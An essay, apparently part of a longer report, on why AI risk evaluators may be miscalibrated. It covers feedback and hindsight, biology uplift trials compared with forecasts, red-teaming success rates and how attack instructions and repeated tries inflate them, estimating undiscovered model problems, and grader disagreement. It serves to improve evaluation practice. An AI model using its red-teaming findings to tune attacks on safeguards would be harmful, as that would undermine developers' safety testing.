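Some professionals are barely overconfident. When American weather forecasters gave a chance of rain, it rained about that often. Plous contrasts them with physicians whose estimates of the chance that a patient had pneumonia were usually much too high. He also lists expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers as well calibrated, and notes that all the well-calibrated groups get regular feedback.

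Forecasters have several other advantages. They answer the same question every day and state a probability, so they can't later count a vague phrase as a correct prediction. They also learn whether it rained whatever they forecast, and the forecast doesn't affect the weather. A physician who thinks a patient doesn't have pneumonia may send them home and never hear from them again. A patient who gets antibiotics may recover even if the diagnosis was wrong.

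AI evaluators rarely have these advantages when they predict what harm an AI system will cause after release. Experience with such predictions can make them more confident without making them more accurate.

### Silence and hindsight

The simplest problem is a lack of feedback. Clinicians seldom hear about their incorrect diagnoses, and Staal and colleagues note that people often take the absence of feedback as a sign that they were right. Evaluation teams probably draw the same conclusion when a year passes after a release without reported problems. If a case of misuse comes to light two years later, the developer may have replaced the model and half the team, which would make it hard to connect the misuse to any particular judgment, such as a decision to stop a red-team exercise after two weeks.

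When an outcome does become known, hindsight tends to make people remember having expected it, so they learn little from an event that should have surprised them. An evaluator who thought a serious jailbreak was fairly unlikely may, after one appears, remember mainly having worried about it. If the assessment said only that the team "could not rule out" such an attack, the evaluator has no written estimate to check that memory against.

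People also judge a decision partly by its outcome. Decision theorists recommend judging it by how people reached it, because luck affects the result, but Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) argue that people cannot ignore outcomes when they do this. A team whose careless assessment is followed by an uneventful release will tend to earn a good reputation, while a careful assessment that gave a 5% chance of an incident will look like a blunder if the incident happens.

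### The models nobody released

In 1978, the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth proposed an explanation for how people can stay confident in their poor judgment despite years of experience. An employer sees how the applicants she hires perform, but never sees how the ones she rejected would have done. If most applicants would have done well anyway, most of her hires will succeed, and she will credit her judgment.

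The same arithmetic applies to releases. Suppose 100 models are up for release, and five of them would cause a serious incident. A team with no skill that approves all 100 is right 95 times. The table compares that team with three others that each hold back 20 models.

| Team | Models released | Uneventful releases | Harmful models among those held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 95 (95%) | None held back |
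| Holds back 20 at random | 80 | 76 on average (95%) | 1 of 20 on average |
| Holds back 20 with real skill | 80 | 78 (97.5%) | 3 of 20 |
| Holds back 20, all of them harmless | 80 | 75 (94%) | 0 of 20 |

The last team's warnings are worse than useless, yet 94% of its releases go well. The skilled team's visible record is only a few points better, and it would take hundreds of releases to be reasonably sure that the difference wasn't luck. The models the teams held back would be much better evidence of skill, since three of the skilled team's 20 were harmful and none of the last team's were, but nobody finds out what those models would have done. Einhorn and Hogarth modeled this process formally and found that people can learn to be overconfident in poor judgment, and stay that way, under a wide range of conditions.

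Evaluators occasionally learn by accident what happened to the cases they rejected. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, recount how a 1979 law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had at first rejected largely because of impressions from interviews. By the end of their training and a year of postgraduate work, these students did not differ meaningfully from those the school had originally accepted. The interviewers could have gone on for decades without learning this, because the students they had picked were doing fine.

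Something similar could happen in AI if a developer withholds a model as too dangerous and a competitor then releases a comparable one without special safeguards. This comparison would be less clean than the one in Houston because the models and their users would differ. It would still be some of the only evidence available on whether the first developer's evaluators were right.

### Looking for hits

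Even where the evidence exists, people tend to count the cases that support their judgments. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that calculating a success rate requires attention to the occasions when the event didn't happen, which takes more effort and memory than counting successes. An evaluator may remember four jailbreaks that the red team predicted and outsiders later found. To know how good the red team is, she also needs to know how many jailbreaks outsiders found that the team had missed, and how many the team predicted that never turned up. Attempts to train people to look for evidence against their beliefs have mostly failed, though Einhorn and Hogarth mention one that had some success.

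A good checklist can make this worse. In a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, which Einhorn and Hogarth describe, car mechanics and novices used a diagram listing the possible causes of a breakdown. The diagram looked complete, and neither group noticed when causes were missing. Evaluators using a safety framework that divides danger into categories such as biology, cybersecurity and loss of control might likewise be confident that they had covered everything because they had assessed every category.

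People can also easily interpret ambiguous evidence as support for what they already believe. Dana and colleagues use "sensemaking" to mean interviewers' ability to make sense of virtually anything a candidate says. Someone who checks a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions is in a similar position. She may interpret an odd remark as confusion if she expects the model to be harmless, or as an accidental sign of bad intentions if she expects to find them.

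### Predictions that change the outcome

Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives them better service. They do tip better, perhaps because of the service, and he concludes that he is a good judge of customers.

*Why Bother with Experiments?* (Hogarth, 1985) quotes the physician Lewis Thomas on a New York doctor who was famous in the early twentieth century for diagnosing typhoid fever before anyone else could. He did it by feeling patients' tongues as he went from bed to bed. A week or so later the patients did develop typhoid, because he was spreading it with his fingers. He and his colleagues took every new infection as another correct diagnosis.

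If a team of AI evaluators declares a model low-risk, the developer may monitor it less closely and so discover fewer incidents, which then makes the team's judgment seem correct even if it was wrong.

Warnings, by contrast, usually prevent what they predict. If a team warns of an attack, the developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, the team can credit the safeguards. If an attack happens anyway, the warning was also right. Since neither outcome counts against the warning, the team can't learn from it that they are too cautious. This is one reason to expect errors in both directions to persist.

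The waiter could test his judgment by giving good service to some customers he expects to tip badly, and poor service to some he expects to tip well. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that he risks losing income if his judgment is good, and they doubt that most people would take that risk to find out. Deliberately releasing a model that seems dangerous would be an unacceptable version of this experiment. But a developer could randomly choose some of its supposedly low-risk models and monitor them as closely as its high-risk ones. This would cost money but wouldn't make the models less safe, and it would show whether the low-risk models had few known problems only because they were monitored less closely.

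### Does feedback help?

Providing feedback should help if a lack of it is a large part of the problem, but in the trials so far it has helped mainly on easy cases.

Staal and colleagues randomly assigned Dutch medical interns to three groups, and 116 completed the experiment. All of them diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group got no feedback, another learned after each X-ray whether their diagnosis was right, and the third also got the correct diagnosis with an explanation. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without help. Confidence explained 5% of the variation in accuracy in the group without feedback, 12% in the group told only whether they were right, and 19% in the group given explanations.

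Much of the improvement may have come from better diagnosis. Interns without feedback were right 49% of the time, and their confidence averaged 5.7 out of 10. Those who got explanations were right 68% of the time with an average confidence of 6.4, so their accuracy rose much more than their confidence. On the difficult X-rays, confidence explained only 1% or 2% of the variation in every group, but only two of the ten test X-rays were difficult, too few to say much about hard cases.

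*Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) tested feedback on harder material. Sixty-nine trainee general practitioners diagnosed 12 written cases, and half of them saw the correct diagnosis after each one. Both groups got a little over 40% right and were overconfident overall. Feedback made no significant difference to how well their confidence matched their accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, the trainees who got feedback were less confident than the others when they were right, but not when they were wrong. They had probably learned that they made a lot of mistakes, but not how to tell which diagnoses were wrong.

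An earlier study found that the same kind of feedback improved calibration among both doctors and students. The cases in that study were easy, however, and Kuhn and colleagues suspect that participants may have learned to state high confidence every time. On easy cases, this would make them well calibrated even if they couldn't tell which of their answers were more likely to be right.

Laboratory studies of ordinary people are not much more encouraging. *Across-subject correlation between confidence and accuracy* (Jin, Verhaeghen and Rahnev, 2022) combined 213 datasets, mostly from tests of memory and perception. People who were more confident on average were also somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of .22. The correlation did not differ significantly between studies that gave feedback after each answer and those that didn't. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial,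 because the studies with feedback differed from the others in many ways.

Kuhn and colleagues suggest that feedback may need to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, so that people learn which signs predict their own mistakes. Experienced doctors, for example, sometimes notice that they have slowed down and treat that as a hint that a case is difficult. An evaluation team could look for similar signs in its own work, such as whether the last round of elicitation was still raising the model's score. If scores that were still rising often turned out to be too low, the team would have a reason to be less sure of the next score that was still rising when testing stopped.

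## Checking capability evaluations against trials with real people

An evaluation team that predicts catastrophic misuse may never learn whether it was right, but it can test part of its reasoning. When a model scores well on a biology test, evaluators worry that it would help an untrained person do harm. The person would have to get better answers from the model than from the internet, turn them into a workable plan, and carry it out by hand. Researchers call the improvement in people's performance caused by access to a model "uplift", and measure it by comparing a group given a model with a group given only the internet. Biology is the best-documented case because people forecast both a test score and the uplift before they knew the results.

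### A test score that came years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025, describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute asked them when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this only after 2030. The institute then tested current models with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

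Because o3 came so soon, much of the respondents' error must have been about what models could already nearly do. Still, this is only one outcome, so it counts as one miss, not 68. The institute thinks models had probably also reached another of the survey's thresholds, on long written questions about biological threats, which would be a second miss in the same direction.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

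In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether models help beginners with real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, with minimal instructions, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who assessed the work did not know who had used a model.

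The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, which was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

Nine successes are too few to measure uplift precisely. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

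Other results point to a modest benefit. In the model group, 69% completed the cell culture task, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five of the trial's tasks, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the model was no help.

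### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows these forecasts and the success rates that the trial's team had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The last column is the model group's rate divided by the internet group's.

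| Who predicted | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

The forecasts for the model group were far too high, and the small size of the trial can't explain that. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have finished, and the chance of four or fewer doing so would have been less than one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the chance of that result would have been less than one in 200.

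The forecasts of uplift are harder to fault. A ratio of 2.3 lies inside the trial's confidence interval, so the typical forecaster may have been roughly right about how much models multiply a beginner's chances and mainly overestimated the chances themselves. This is clearest for the virologists, who made the worst predictions of both success rates but whose medians imply that models help only a little, close to the pooled estimate of 1.32 for the three core tasks. The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any one virologist believed. Their main mistake was to overrate beginners, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn.

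Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best, and that forecasting skill may matter more than knowledge of the subject. The evidence for this is thin, because none of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant and only 17 virologists took part. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, superforecasters ranked first, biosecurity experts second and virologists last in just over three-quarters of the samples.

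The survey also wasn't designed to cover people who evaluate models for a living. The closest evidence of their view is the planning team's assumption, which was further off than the median forecast. A planning assumption isn't quite a prediction, but the team had based it on expert advice and pilot tests. Cloning and virus production were much harder for beginners than the team expected, while cell culture was easier.

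The two studies suggest that experts underestimate how well models do on tests and overestimate how much beginners can do with the models' help. Someone who made both mistakes would have noticed the models' ability late and then been too alarmed by it.

### Where the help got lost

A second uplift study helps to locate the problem because it tested models of the same generation on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight tests. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, where o3 had caught up with the best virologists, novices with models scored 0.277 out of 1, compared with 0.051 for novices with only the internet and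 0.222 for experts.

Mid-2025 models helped beginners a great deal with written questions and much less, if at all, with laboratory work. Even on written questions, novices failed to benefit from some of the models' ability. On most of the tests that allowed the comparison, the best model alone did better than novices using models. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 0.492 and the novices 0.253.

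Hong and colleagues suggest that tests written by experts, in technical language, are a poor guide to how much a model can help beginners. Experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, but the beginners in the laboratory often couldn't do these things, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, participants in the model group came to see the models as less helpful, while those in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because many laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe.

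*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to challenge the common interpretation that hands-on skill protects society from misuse whatever the models can do. In the cloning task, 60 people in the model group got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them used a combination that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. Many of the others had already failed at a planning step that they could have done entirely on a computer, often after bad advice from a model.

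Models can improve at planning much faster than beginners can improve at hands-on lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on lab inexperience as a security strategy. Better advice from newer models is a good reason to expect more uplift, but only another trial can settle whether beginners would act on it successfully, since forecasters did badly on that kind of question last time.

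Test designers are also trying to narrow the gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because charts picked for scientific papers may be tidier than what people see in a laboratory. Such a test should reflect laboratory work more closely, but it still doesn't measure how a beginner performs with the model's help.

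### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Half of it does. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI, including Todd's own, and found that forecasts of test scores were much too low:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
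| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most other people's. Forecasts about open problems in mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a Millennium Prize-class problem around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

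Todd blames part of the error on misreading scores. A forecaster who sees a model's score rise from 2% to 4% may expect it to rise by another two points next, but when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the score doubles again. Evaluators who see a low score on a dangerous-capability test could easily make the same mistake and conclude that they have years to prepare.

The other half of the pattern, that people overestimate real-world effects, mostly doesn't hold outside biology. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. They were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. None of these measures resembles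 a beginner doing difficult manual work alone, so they don't contradict the laboratory result, but they show that forecasts of real-world effects shouldn't be lowered as a general rule.

Todd's scoring also makes the superforecasters' success with the Active Site trial look less impressive, because they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. A group that habitually predicts low numbers will look skilled when the outcome is low, and both outcomes in the trial were low. The evidence of their skill would be much stronger if they also beat the virologists on a trial in which models helped a lot.

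Later uplift trials support a narrower version of the pattern, in which a model's answers impress experts more than they improve people's work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote hypothetical attack plans with or without help from an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which were model-assisted. They rated 19% to 69% of the model-assisted plans as containing expert-level instruction, depending on the domain (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear). But the model made a material difference only in the radiological domain, where Amazon added safeguards and retested before wider release. The chemical and radiological plans had almost the same share of expert-level ratings, 69% and 68%, so the ratings did not show which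 of these two domains had material uplift.

To count as a material difference, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of earlier plans. A domain that missed this high threshold may still have had some uplift. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are expert predictions of what would work, much like the predictions the virologists got wrong.

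People overestimate the effects of interventions outside AI too. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters, on average, expect larger effects than social science experiments later find.

### Accuracy on the trial and views on risk

The forecasters who best predicted the trial rated the danger much as everyone else did, which suggests that predicting the trial well was not a sign of understanding the danger. Parry and colleagues asked everyone for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3% overall and 0.18% among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately. That difference is small compared with the disagreement among individuals, since the middle half of all the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

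Learning the result had little effect on the median estimate of the risk, which fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. This response is defensible because an outbreak also depends on whether anyone attempts an attack, what else the attackers need and laboratory accidents, none of which a trial with beginners measures. For the same reason, a good record of predicting the results of uplift trials is little help in deciding whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

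The estimates also varied much less in the second survey. By then, the respondents had seen both the result and one another's forecasts, so some of this agreement may come from copying.

People can also be poor at predicting what they will conclude from a test result. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top virologists. o3 then matched them, but the institute's next panel still gave a median of 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two panels had different members and slightly different definitions. Still, if the first panel had judged the test's significance correctly, the second panel's estimate should have been much closer to 1.5%. The experts gave the result either too much weight beforehand or too little afterwards.

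### When the test score is too low

A high score can exaggerate the help people would get, but weak elicitation can also make a score too low. Zhang and colleagues found a likely case on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions. Models working alone averaged 0.107, and the best scored 0.211. Novices who knew little biology scored 0.278 when working with models. The researchers asked the models each question directly, without examples, while the novices could go back and forth with several models, compare their answers and use one that searches the web. A developer who took 0.211 as the most these models could contribute would have underestimated them.

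It is uncertain how much of the gain came from the better setup, because some answers may have leaked. A few participants found questions from this test posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) asked AI agents to choose the next experiment in 20 situations from real laboratory records. The best agent met only 41% of the grading criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed. Whether to rely on the hinted or the unhinted score depends on who will use the model. An experienced biologist may well know enough to supply the hint, but a beginner probably doesn't, so the unhinted score is the better guide for beginners.

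The same applies to elicitation in general. If a team draws out everything a model can do and treats the score as a forecast of what beginners will achieve, it will usually raise a false alarm. Testing with plain questions may give false reassurance if the team treats the score as a ceiling for skilled attackers. Hong and colleagues warn that their own trial may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, because a determined group could have more capable people and better tools than the trial did.

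### Forecast, run the trial, adjust the test's weight

An evaluation team can find out how far to trust its tests by predicting the results of uplift trials. Before the trial, the team should use the model's test scores to predict the success rate with the model, the rate without it and the ratio between them, and write down each prediction with a range that it is 90% sure contains the answer. It should predict all three because a team can be badly wrong about the rates and still be about right about the ratio, as the virologists may have been. Each member should answer alone before any discussion. The team should also record how much each possible result would change its view of the risk, as the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents did, so that nobody can dismiss an unwelcome result as unimportant afterward.

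The team can compare its own judgments with outside forecasts. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, but AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how a given trial result would change the risk of an outbreak.

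The trial has to be large enough to show whether the team is wrong. If about 6% of people succeed without a model, detecting a doubling reliably takes roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. A smaller trial can score intermediate steps, which far more people reach. Asking participants whether the model helped can't replace measuring their performance. When the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

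Once the results are in, the team uses a standard formula to score every forecast against the simplest baseline, a forecast that the model makes no difference. If the baseline is repeatedly more accurate, the test scores add nothing to the team's predictions of uplift.

Otherwise the team can adjust the weight it gives the test. Suppose that in four trials it expected success to double, based on its test scores, and success rose 1.4-fold on average. Two successive 1.4-fold increases make roughly one doubling, so the real effect was about half the predicted one on a logarithmic scale. If the team would predict a tripling from the next model's scores, it should halve that effect in the same way and forecast an increase of about 1.7-fold, the square root of three. If the measured effects had been larger than predicted, the same calculation would raise the forecast. The team should adjust the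 weight only slightly after one trial as imprecise as Active Site's, and it shouldn't apply a weight learned from beginners to experts.

The weight will also go out of date as models improve. After seeing the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7% of the model group would succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Both forecasts are close to the 2025 result, and Rodriguez and colleagues' findings are a reason to think they may be too low. If 20% succeeded in a repeat, the respondents would have underestimated the models after overestimating them in 2025.

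## Checking what red-teaming misses

A red-teaming exercise produces a list of problems and, often, the share of attacks that worked. Neither result shows how many problems the team missed, so a short list may mean that the model is safe or that the search was weak.

### How the exercise shapes the result

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automated attackers. The people ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. Some exercises lasted 30 minutes and others two weeks. Some attackers had only a chat window, while others had programming access to AI agents already in use. In some exercises the attackers marked which answers were harmful, and in others software scored each answer. Some published reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

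A low success rate in red-teaming may reflect the attackers' instructions almost as much as the model. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them into 45 versions, and had the same AI attacker follow each version against five models. When the instructions included worked examples, 21.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model did (1.31). The result for worked examples is less certain, because the instructions that included them also differed in other ways. People might also respond to instructions differently from an AI attacker.

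### Why a success rate is not a failure rate among users

A red team's success rate depends heavily on how many times it tries each request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if a request gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, making it 392 times gives a 98% chance of at least one harmful answer. They chose 392 because a published comparison reported success rates of 89% for an attack method that had 392 tries at each request and 31% for a method that had one. A user who makes the request once has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, whatever success rate the red team reports.

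The choice of prompts matters too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that other researchers had written as violations of AI companies' usage policies. One was a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova's team judged only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation. A model that answers the other nine will seem unsafe on this test, though its answers may not violate any policy.

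In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found sources of error at every stage of safety testing. Commonly used test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If 75 attacks out of 150 succeed, the true success rate for prompts of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%, and real requests may be quite different. Reasonable choices about the technical setup also moved the success rate between 71% and 85% for the same attack on the same model.

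A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) allows a rare comparison with ordinary users. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe how five organizations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested with fixed prompts, with red-teamers and with ordinary users. Annotators then judged whether each application had broken its rules, such as a ban on revealing the plots of TV shows. NIST (2025) gives these example scores, on a scale where 10 is the greatest risk:

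| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| TV guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

Red-teamers got higher scores than ordinary users for all three applications, as expected, since they were trying to cause failures. But the gap was about half a point for the travel planner and about two points for the TV guide, so no single correction would turn a red-team score into a score for ordinary use. Three low-stakes applications can't establish a general pattern. Predicting failure rates from users' own conversations is a more direct approach.

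### Estimating what nobody found

Two teams that search the same model separately can estimate how many problems both of them missed. Suppose team A finds 30 distinct problems, team B finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 30 problems, or 40%. If B is equally good at finding the problems A missed, its 24 finds are 40% of the total:

*estimated total* = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the teams found 42 problems (30 + 24 − 12), which leaves about 18 that neither found. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. Software engineers have adapted it to estimate the number of undiscovered defects, in work cited by *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026).

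The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With 10 shared problems instead of 12, the estimated total would be 72, and with 15 it would be 48.

The estimate is also too low when both teams look in the same places, which is a bigger problem. Suppose a model has 100 problems, 40 of them easy to find and 60 hard. Each team finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 30 problems in all. On average they will share about 15, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of 30 × 30 / 15 = 60, when the real total is 100. Together the teams have found 45 problems, so they would think they had missed 15 when they had missed 55. Problems that neither team could find, perhaps because they appear only in a language nobody on either team speaks, don't affect the estimate.

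The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on cybersecurity and the other on biology, they will find few of the same problems, however thorough they are. The overlap will also look too small if the teams describe the same problem differently and nobody notices. Someone outside both teams should therefore match the lists, using a rule written beforehand for what counts as the same problem. The teams should test the same version of the model, cover the same types of harm and not compare notes until they finish. Within those limits, having different backgrounds and methods makes them less likely to share blind spots.

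This exercise can also test a team's confidence. Before seeing B's list, team A could write down what share of the model's problems it thinks it has found. B's list suggests that A found 12 in 24, or 50%. If A had written 90%, it was probably overconfident, and any blind spots the teams share would put its true share below 50%. If A had written 50%, the match would be weaker evidence that its confidence was justified, since both teams might have missed the same large group of problems.

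Another method works when the developer has a random sample of real use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on a technique for estimating the chance that the next animal a biologist sees will belong to a new species. If many kinds of failure have appeared only once so far, more new kinds are probably still to come. Li and colleagues tried their method on about 5,000 recorded sessions with AI coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. They needed about 3,000 sessions on average to establish with high confidence that the next one had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind.

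The method requires a lot of testing to provide modest assurance. It also requires sessions that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way, but red-teamers deliberately choose unusual prompts. The method therefore complements a comparison of two red teams but can't replace it.

### When expert graders disagree

All these figures depend on someone deciding which answers count as failures. Even in the NIST pilot, where the rules were as simple as not spoiling a TV show, annotators could not tell in 111 of 741 judgments whether an application had broken a rule.

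Mental health is much harder. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford study in which three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers by four AI models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They first spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practicing. They then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

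The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and values below .40 conventionally count as poor. These are the results for five of the eight factors:

| Factor | One psychiatrist's rating | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chatbot's limits clear | .087 | .223 |
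| Likelihood of harm | .161 | .366 |
| Severity of harm | .186 | .406 |
| Correctness | .204 | .434 |
| Active listening | .295 | .556 |

Ratings of answers about suicide differed from the psychiatrists' mean by 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.46 points for answers about attention deficit disorder. Disagreement was about as large for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations as for answers about suicide.

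The low correlations probably exaggerate how much the psychiatrists disagreed. Correlations fall when answers are similar in quality, because there are few real differences to detect, and ratings in this study were typically only about half a point from the mean. The study also had just three raters, all trained in the United States, and none rated the same answer twice, so each rater's consistency is unknown. But the psychiatrists' differences followed a clear pattern, which random error wouldn't produce.

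The pattern is clearest in the scores for the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 because those answers didn't explicitly remind the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 answers that the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2. The two could agree on what an answer said and still score it differently because they had different standards for what a chatbot should tell its users.

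#### Why averaging doesn't help

Averaging reduces random error, but it can't settle a disagreement about what to measure. Suppose strict graders give an answer a 2, lenient graders give it a 4, and the developer requires an average of 3. A panel of 70 lenient graders and 30 strict ones gives the answer 3.4, so it passes. With the numbers reversed, it gets 2.6 and fails. A larger panel makes the average more stable, but the result still depends on the mix of strict and lenient graders the developer invited.

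Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that more than 100 psychiatrists polled at a professional meeting also split almost evenly in their ratings of safety, empathy and correctness. Developers already use large panels. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its desired behavior. Clinicians with different views of how a chatbot should respond might measure a larger or smaller improvement.

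Agreement can be much higher when graders have specific criteria. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who rated how chatbots handled suicide risk had an agreement of about .77. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses to Users Demonstrating Psychosis* (2026) also found substantial agreement, using criteria that clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write. The criteria have to settle the disputed question, for example by stating whether a chatbot must say it is an AI. Detail alone isn't enough, since the Stanford psychiatrists also had detailed scales.

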